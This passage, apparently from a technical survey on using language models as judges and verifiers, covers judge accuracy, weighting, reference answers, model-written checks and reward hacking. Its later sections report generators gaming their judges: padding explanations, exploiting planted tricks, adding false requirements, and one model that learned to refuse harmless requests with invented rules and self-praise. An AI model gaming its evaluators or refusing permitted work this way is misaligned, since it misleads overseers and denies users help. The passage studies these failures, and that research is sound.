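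A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and each judge is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. If their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%, the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. Only one set of better-than-chance accuracies produces those three numbers, so one can calculate the accuracies from the agreement rates without knowing any correct answers.

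The calculation fails if judges share mistakes. Suppose shared errors make the second and third judges agree 62% of the time instead of 56%. Working backwards now gives accuracies of 78%, 92% and 64%, so the method would give the second judge more weight than the first, even though the first is the most accurate. Judges from one family could cause this error, and so could strong judges from different families. Weaver's basic model also assumes independence, though its results show that it can work well when the assumption is only roughly true.

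Kohli found much less benefit from weighting. Established methods closed at most 11% of the shortfall relative to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. The judges in that study had similar error rates on MNLI, between 28% and 36%, so there was little reason to trust one over another. In the Weaver study, the judges' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting can reduce the influence of bad judges, but it can't correct an error that all the good ones make. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues added judges, up to 15, accuracy rose by as much as 8.5 points over the best single judge. Each new judge contributed less, which they attribute to biases that the judges share on hard questions.

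## Judges that are weaker or know different things

A judge from an unrelated family may still be too weak to spot the generator's mistakes or may lack the facts that an answer depends on. Developers often have to accept this because strong judges take more computation to run, and there may be no stronger model to judge the newest generator.

### Why strong generators' mistakes are harder to catch

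Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, as both generators and judges. As noted earlier, their Qwen2.5-72B judge rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions but 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Those two rates alone don't show whether the gap arose because Qwen3-32B is a stronger generator or because it belongs to the same model family as the judge.

The rest of the study suggests that judges miss more wrong solutions mainly because the generator is stronger. Judges from other model families also rejected fewer wrong solutions as generators became stronger, and the same happened on general knowledge and logical reasoning problems. Harder problems don't explain the decline, because the comparison used only problems on which every generator had written at least one wrong solution. The decline also appeared with three different judging prompts and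 with judges trained to reason at length.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake the generator makes. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two people get an even sum if each picks one of the first six primes. Its solution correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the sum is always even. A judge can reject this without knowing the right answer, 13/18, because the solution contradicts itself. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there, so the judge has to notice the missing case.

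To check this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These faults became rarer as the generators became more capable. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the change in mistakes caused the drop in rejections.

The two rejection rates lead to very different verifier gains. Suppose the weaker generator is right 50% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions. Out of 100 solutions, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 16 of the 50 wrong ones, so 74% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of about 24 points. Suppose the stronger generator is right 80% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its correct solutions. Out of 100 solutions, the judge accepts 76 of the 80 correct ones and about 17 of the 20 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted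 solutions are correct, a gain of about 2 points.

Even if the judge still rejected 68% of the stronger generator's wrong solutions, the gain would fall to about 12 points. The higher starting accuracy therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 22 points lost, and the harder mistakes for the other 10.

A good judge can therefore bring a weak generator close to a stronger one. On mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time, Gemma 2 9B alone scored 10.3 points below Gemma 2 27B. With GPT-4o judging both, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B scored 95.4% with GPT-4o as its judge, about the same as GPT-4o's own 95.2%, but it already scored 93.8% alone. GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem to judge, compared with 482 to write the solution itself.

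### How far a judge's own ability matters

Better problem solvers are usually better judges. Zhou and colleagues measured judging by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Averaged over all problems, a judge's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own success rate at solving problems.

The link between solving problems and judging solutions is weaker when the problems are very hard or very easy. On one set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as judges. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points, so being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

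A weak judge can sometimes replace a strong one, but mostly where neither helps much. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges and found that their accuracy gains were closest on very easy problems, on very hard problems and with strong generators. In those conditions, both judges generally improved accuracy by 10 points or less.

### Small judges for large generators

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested weak judges more directly in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Their benchmark, JETTS, pairs ten generative judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters with eight generators of similar sizes, on mathematics, programming and instruction following. The generator writes ten answers to each prompt, one of them by always taking its most probable token. That method often gives a better answer than sampling does, and the judge has to improve on that answer.

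Because some generators have more room to improve than others, the benchmark uses normalised helpfulness:

helpfulness = (judge − default) / (perfect judge − default)

Here "default" is the score of the answers generated by always choosing the most probable token, "judge" is the score of the answers the judge picks, and "perfect judge" is the score from always picking the best of the ten. If the default scores 60%, the judge 64% and the perfect judge 80%, helpfulness is 0.2. A negative value means using the judge is worse than not using one.

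| Judge | Choosing among ten answers | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |
| SFR-Judge, 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| SFR-Judge, 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| Best reward model for complete answers | 0.113 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model | not tested | 0.195 |

These are averages over all generators and tasks, and the individual results differ widely. In mathematics, judges about a tenth of the generator's size, such as an 8B judge with a 70B generator, had negative helpfulness on average. Larger judges did better with the same generators, but none reliably beat a plain majority vote. In instruction following, even relatively small judges helped. In programming, judges choosing among answers did harm on average at every size ratio.

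A weak judge and a strong generator both lower the size ratio, so the ratio can't distinguish their effects. Both probably contribute to the fall in mathematics, since small judges solve fewer problems and large generators make mistakes that are harder to spot.

Size also matters less than training for the particular job. In step-by-step search, the 7B process reward model, which had learned to score unfinished solutions, helped more than any of the 70B generative judges, which lacked that training. Seven of the ten judges did better in mathematics when the generator completed each partial solution before they judged it. Training also explains how Liu and colleagues' 7B judge could guide a 72B generator, since it too was a process reward model for mathematics.

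Standard judge benchmarks can make a small judge look nearly as good as a large one. On RewardBench, Skywork-Critic's 8B version was only about 4 points behind its 70B version, but its helpfulness was less than a quarter of the larger version's. JETTS suggests this is because RewardBench compares answers by different models, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. Answers by one generator look much more alike, so style is less useful for telling them apart.

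JETTS also tested whether a judge's written criticism helps. The judge criticised an answer, the generator could revise it up to nine times, and the judge then picked the best version. This version sometimes beat the default answer and sometimes beat the one picked from ten separate answers, but it never clearly beat both. The judge praised some wrong answers for being easy to follow. It also complained about the style of some correct answers, and the generator occasionally made those answers wrong in response. The judges and generators in JETTS date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may write more useful critiques.

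### When the judge can't solve the problem

When a judge has no reference answer, it often solves the problem itself and compares the results. If its own solution is wrong, it may reject a correct one. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The two bags end up the same if Bob returns either of the two balls that match in colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B gave this answer. GPT-4o, as the judge, also counted two balls out of six that would work, but it gave 1/5 as the correct answer and rejected the solution.

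Such mistakes are common on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini examine GPT-4o's wrongful rejections, and in 39.1% of those on hard problems it found an error in GPT-4o's own solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the judge in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A judge that doesn't know the answer can therefore discard the correct solutions that a generator rarely finds.

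On multiple-choice questions, a judge that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, since a wrong answer matches its choice half the time. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is why their judges fell below 50% on hard logical reasoning problems.

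*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar link when a model had to improve a flawed answer. A large model compared two revisions written by a smaller model, only one of which used feedback from a user. Its judgments were 15.5 points less accurate on requests where it would have needed the feedback to fix the answer itself.

### Recognising a fact without being able to state it

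Factual questions may be an exception to this pattern. Lu and colleagues observed that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as stating it, but a model may recognise a fact that it fails to produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre tested this in *The Future of Facts* (2026) with invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as the cure for a made-up disease.

They trained models from four families on sentences stating these facts and tested them throughout training. All the models learned to tell the true answer from a false one before they could state it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer state the invented ones but stayed better at recognising them. A judge can therefore be useful on facts it can't state itself, at least if its training data mentioned them.

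Updating a fact caused a different problem. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with a new answer and continued training. The models then stated the new answer, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted either the old or the new one. The new data hadn't marked the old answer as false. A judge that correctly states who holds an office today may therefore still accept a generator's outdated answer, and asking it who holds the office wouldn't reveal the fault.

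Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap on real facts when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor check facts about older or little-discussed events. They could check but not state facts about somewhat better-covered events, and could do both for the best-covered ones. Coverage of the topic therefore matters as well as a judge's general ability.

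### When the judge knows more than the generator

A well-informed judge is better for selection because it rejects more false statements. In training, however, a judge that knows more than the generator can encourage it to guess. Suppose the judge knows where a minor poet was born, but the generator can only guess and is right 25% of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, naming a town scores 0.25 on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. Training then makes the generator name towns more often, even though three out of four are wrong. The generator may eventually learn this poet's birthplace, but only the habit of guessing carries over to new questions.

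One remedy is to reward the generator for admitting ignorance. *KnowRL* (2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the generator is right with probability p, answering earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

p must be above 2/3 for guessing to average more than the 1 point for refusing. The generator in the example would average −0.25 by guessing, so it should learn to say that it doesn't know.

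Rewarding refusals can make the generator refuse too often. If it is right half the time, answering earns 0.5 on average and refusing earns 1, so it learns to refuse a question that it could often have answered. It then makes fewer attempts from which it could learn the correct answer. *KARL* (2026) argues that fixed rewards which ignore what the generator knows quickly push it towards refusing. Its method estimates the generator's competence on each question during training and adjusts the reward accordingly. It first trains the generator for accuracy, then teaches it when to refuse.

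Another approach is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *KnowRL* breaks the generator's reasoning into separate facts and rewards the share that a knowledge base supports. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards each sentence according to whether supplied evidence supports it. Both methods discourage false statements in the reasoning, even when the answer is correct. Neither distinguishes true statements the generator knew from those it guessed, because both compare the text only with the evidence.

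These methods change what the reward counts but leave the judge's knowledge unchanged. A direct test would train the same generator separately with two judges, one limited to facts the generator already knows. Without such a test, the danger of a better-informed judge is inferred from how rewards are calculated, and its size in practice is unknown.

### Giving the judge the answer

Developers can make up for a judge's missing knowledge by giving it more to read. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what the judge was shown on seven benchmarks, using three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. This mattered more than which judge they used. They also had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to respect. The final answers were worse than the original ones on instruction following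 and question answering, and on instruction following they got worse with each round of feedback.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that many judges rely on their own knowledge even when given a reference answer, which should help most because the judge then only has to compare two answers. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and instructed 13 judges to mark answers against the reference provided. For example, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. Each judge marked one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement.

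These are the judges' accuracies on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that knew every answer and ignored the reference would score 0% in the last column, because it would accept the original answer and reject the replacement. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement. This problem nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the judge believed, so the judges understood the task. Larger models weren't consistently better, and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

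Few developers would deliberately use a false reference, but a correct one can look false to a judge whose knowledge is out of date. If a record has been broken since the judge was trained, the judge may reject an answer that names the new holder, even when the reference gives the same name.

GPT-5's results suggest that newer models largely avoid this, but *Task Matters* (2025) argues that they may be more biased as judges, because GPT-5.2 did poorly on other tasks when a text contradicted what the model knew. It also found the same tendency in GPT-4o, in a small comparison with human marking. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5 as a judge, so their evidence bears more directly on judging.

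A simple program with no beliefs of its own can compare final answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule-based program accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At these rates, if half of the answers were correct, about 71% of those the language model accepted would be correct, compared with all of those the program accepted.

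Such programs are strict about form and may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. On general science questions, they recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. A developer also needs to know the answer in advance, so these programs are suitable for training and testing but not for selecting an answer to a new question.

### Programs written by a model

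Where no reference answer exists, a model can write a program that checks the result. The program might run the generator's code on test cases or confirm that a booking system ended up in the right state. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models write such programs. They gave 19 models the instructions and working environment for 222 tasks and had them write a checking program for each task. They ran the programs on 4,993 solutions that the models hadn't seen, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

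| Model that wrote the programs | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% |

All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with strong generators. Judges nearly always accepted these generators' correct solutions but often failed to reject their wrong ones.

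The high rejection rates are partly misleading because a program that rejects everything catches every invalid solution. Such programs caused about 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the programs rejected every solution to their task. A program like that doesn't help choose an answer in best-of-N, and in training it withholds the reward from every correct solution.

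Many of these failures came from requirements the model had invented. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The program rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. In a shopping task, a program had to count three office items but didn't recognise headphones as one of them.

The models could test their programs before submitting them, but the tests often repeated the same assumption. In the banking task, the model's own sample solution also left out the query. In other cases, the model used up its test runs and submitted a program that had never accepted a complete solution. More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score. Yin and colleagues recommend testing each program on several different valid solutions, though they didn't measure how much this would help.

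### Do checks work on a new generator's answers?

A program can overfit to one generator's answers, just as a trained judge can. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had language models write small sets of Python checks to predict whether GPT-4.1's answers were correct. The models revised the checks using examples of answers that had been wrongly accepted or rejected. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the checks, unchanged, to answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

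The table shows F1 scores for checks written by two of the five models tested. The scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when checks accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4's checks on GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4's checks on Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 80.1 | 74.8 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 79.6 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
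| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 85.1 | 49.7 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 42.6 | 37.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Most of the checks worked about as well on the new generator, but both models' checks did much worse on ComplexFuncBench. On Gemini's answers to that benchmark, the first-draft checks by four of the five models scored exactly 49.7, which suggests that they gave nearly every answer the same verdict. F1 scores also depend on how many answers are correct, so some of the changes may reflect the generators' different success rates. Because both generators answered the same questions, the test doesn't show how well the checks would work on new questions.

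The checks can also help a generator while it is still working. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka let GPT-4.1 run them on a draft before giving its final answer, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench and from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME. The gains on the other two benchmarks were smaller. The checks had been fitted to GPT-4.1's own earlier answers, which may have made them unusually useful to it.

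Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured transfer in more detail. They trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to repair faulty software and to write tests for the repairs. During reinforcement learning, the model earned rewards for tests that failed on wrong repairs, many of which the researchers made by inserting bugs into its own code. They then tried the tests on wrong repairs from less and less familiar sources:

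| Source of the wrong repairs | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Kinds of inserted bug used in training | 91% |
| Other kinds of inserted bug | 84% |
| Bugs written by a model not used in training | 79% |
| Real failed repairs by other generators | 74% |

The fall from 91% to 74% can't be attributed to the new generator alone, because the kind of mistake also changed, from inserted bugs to real failed repairs. Still, the tests rejected only 62% of the real failures before reinforcement learning, so most of what the model learned carried over.

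Tests that reject most wrong repairs can still accept more wrong repairs than correct ones if most repairs are wrong. In another comparison, the trained model's tests accepted 80% of correct repairs and 12.6% of wrong ones. If only 10 of 100 repairs were correct, tests with these rates would accept 8 correct repairs and about 11 wrong ones.

The trained judge also helped a generator that hadn't been trained with it. When Mohsin and colleagues kept the original model as the generator and replaced only its judge with the trained one, the share of problems solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. They found no sign that the trained judge helped the original generator less than it helped the trained generator, although both generators came from the same base model.

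Mohsin and colleagues also tried penalising individual checks within a test for rejecting correct repairs, a common fault in *VerifierBench*. The tests then accepted 84% of alternative correct repairs, up from 78%, and became better at judging repairs by other generators.

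## How a generator comes to exploit its judge

A judge's error rates stay much the same as long as the generator doesn't change. But training changes the generator in response to the judge's scores, and it can come to write mostly answers that the judge gets wrong. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of a generator's answers at the start may wrongly accept nearly all of them by the end, even though the judge hasn't changed. This is called reward hacking, and it makes the scores rise while quality stays flat or falls.

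### Three kinds of error

A judge and a generator can share an error. If both have learned the same wrong date for a battle, the judge accepts the generator's wrong answer from the start, so selection can't remove it and training tends to reinforce it.

In a judge-only error, only the judge has the date wrong. It rejects the generator's correct answer, so the generator loses some reward on that one question. The judge would accept its own wrong date, but the generator never writes it.

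Suppose the judge gives higher marks to any answer that mentions having checked the sources. This error is exploitable because the generator can add such a remark to every answer, right or wrong. The error affects few answers while the generator rarely makes the remark, but training will make the remark more common.

A judge from another model family tends to share fewer errors with the generator, which helps it select answers. But it also has errors of its own, and the generator can learn to exploit any that its text sometimes triggers. Training can then move the generator towards errors that only the judge used to make. This is one reason a judge that works well for selecting answers can work badly for training.

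### How training finds a weakness

None of this requires the generator to know that it has a judge. A trick spreads once the generator has tried it and the judge has rewarded it often enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express this as a product:

exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × chance that the judge accepts it

The generator wrote 256 answers per training step. If 1% of the answers use a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the trick earns about 2.3 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 4% of answers but is accepted only 30% of the time earns about 3.1, so training should amplify it first, even though the judge accepts it less often.

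Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator, mathematics problems and seven judges that could see the correct answer. The tricks were 14 kinds of nearly empty answer with no real solution. In all 12 main runs where the generator came to exploit its judge, the trick with the highest exposure before training took over first. The trick that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six of them.

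All 12 of these runs used hard problems. Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO, which gives a trick a larger advantage on problems the generator rarely solves. An empty answer gets an advantage of +2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only +0.54 if five real solutions also pass.

A more accurate judge wasn't always safer. Fine-tuning raised one judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but on hard problems the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge was exploited more often because it accepted the most successful tricks more often.

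Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks by mixing them into the generator's fine-tuning data. Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original model used any of them, and generators without planted tricks did not exploit the judge in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which trick will spread first, but not how often an ordinary generator would find one on its own.

### Score and quality under growing pressure

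Best-of-N also searches for a judge's errors, even though the generator doesn't change. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's usual ones is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive this, let u be the share of the generator's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, the probability density of u is N · u^(N−1), so the highest-scoring answers become almost N times as likely. The KL divergence is the average of log(N · u^(N−1)) over the selected answers. The average of log u over these answers is −1/N, which gives the formula.

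The derivation assumes that no two answers get the same score. In general the formula is an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.52, while the formula gives 0.64.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this scale in an experiment whose design later researchers have reused. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold judge, as a stand-in for real quality. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against these smaller reward models and measured the results with the gold judge.

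The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N curve gives:

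| N | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from results with N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with N up to 60,000. The gold score rose higher before declining when the reward model was larger or had more training data. The generator's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

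### Random errors and exploitable errors

Random noise in the scores can't easily explain why quality eventually falls. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average, and one that scores 4 points above is expected to be 2 points better. Half of the apparent gain is false, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

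Gupta and Joshi apply a similar distinction to judges that accept or reject answers. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. What matters is then

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The difference, J, is 0.5, so the generator still learns in the right direction but with half the signal a perfect judge would give. It learns nothing if J is zero and learns to favor wrong answers if J is negative.

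In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The Qwen result may overstate how much noise is tolerable, because random rewards raised the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same test. Some of the test problems may have been in Qwen's training data.

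Exploitable errors can do much more damage. In another experiment in the survey, the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained a certain word, and the generator's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the generator didn't exploit it. In a third experiment, faulty programming tests raised the training score by 8.4 points but didn't change accuracy on new problems, because the generator hadn't learned to write more wrong programs that passed the tests.

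Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of checker error in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. In this task, a set of rules allows or blocks an action, and the generator explains which facts of the case decided the outcome. A good explanation cites the facts that mattered and no others. They used different faulty checkers to train a 4-billion-parameter generator whose true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

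| Checker used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Missing one of the rules | 0.840, 0.875 |
| Misreads each fact 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.648, 0.678 |
| Misreads each fact 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Doesn't penalise needless facts | 0.639, 0.667 |

The checker that ignored needless facts tested only whether the cited facts were enough to decide the case. The generator learned to pad its explanations, in one example citing eight facts where three were enough. In one run, this checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The checker with a missing rule did no clear harm because it still ranked explanations nearly correctly, even though many of its scores were wrong.

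Heavy random noise lowered the true score about as much as padding did. With ten facts per case, misreading each one 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of the scores. But the noisy checkers scored the trained generator too low, while the exploited checker gave near-perfect scores, so the two problems would look different to a developer.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of outcome from tests of each checker and a short pilot run. The tests measured how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. Among checkers with the same rate of wrong preferences, those that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage. They were also worse in repeat runs with different software and a second model, but the size of the effect did not replicate. The checker that allowed padding caused a loss of 0.218 points in the original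 runs and 0.017 to 0.096 points in ten repeats.

### A small generator that fooled larger judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated Gao and colleagues' experiment with recent models. Their gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then used these judges to train three generators (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

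Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, after distillation, which trained them to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. A round of reinforcement learning then mostly stopped the judges from producing badly formatted output.

The generators exploited every judge that scored without reasoning. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores for them collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed better results before it, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it.

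During training with the distilled 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read the Llama generator's answers, it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, cited invented rules as the reason and praised its own refusal, and the gold judge gave these answers high marks. All 100 answers they inspected followed this strategy. The judges' instructions already warned against text designed to win a high score, and stronger warnings to the gold judge didn't help.

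The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two answers to the same request. The Llama generator trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to DeepSeek-R1's 89.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another Llama generator, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the same two sets. It used a different strategy, which included adding false requirements that GPT-4.1 treated as part of the user's request.

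A generator can therefore exploit judges far more capable than itself. An 8-billion-parameter model had more than a million attempts to find text its judge would reward, while the judge stayed the same. It never trained against gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, but what it learned from a small Qwen judge worked on both. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge. Liu and colleagues' results show that trial and error can produce manipulative text, though there is no evidence that the generator planned it.

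The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set gave no warning. On the scale below, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| Qwen3 judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's final scores for the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Low |
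| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point but led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement was among those whose generators scored badly. A high final score wasn't a sign of safety either, since the Llama generator got its high score by fooling the gold judge.

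Only the Llama generator reached this level. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences between the base models explain why the two Qwen generators didn't. Both outside judges the Llama generator fooled came from OpenAI, so these results don't show whether the same answers would fool another company's judge.

### Do exploits work on other judges?

Smaller experiments have tested more model families. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo series that couldn't see the correct answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, but the generators' accuracy on new problems did not clearly improve with any judge. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller generator's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept every answer.

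Wang measured exploitation as the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, divided by the largest rise possible. With the smaller generator, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards, which gives 31/84, or 37%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge reached 67%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge 85%. The Qwen judge, which came from the same family as the generator, was exploited least. It was also the best at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, which probably mattered more than its family.

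Tricks learned from one judge worked only partly on another. Wang had a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge assess wrong answers that had passed the Qwen judges. On the same measure, answers learned from the smallest Qwen judge scored 5% and −18%, so they had almost no success with the Llama judge. Answers learned from the two larger Qwen judges scored between 7% and 36%, though the highest figures include some correct answers that the marking program misread.

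Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found stronger transfer. Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts, and its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou then gave the generator's wrong answers from before and after training to other judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
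| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
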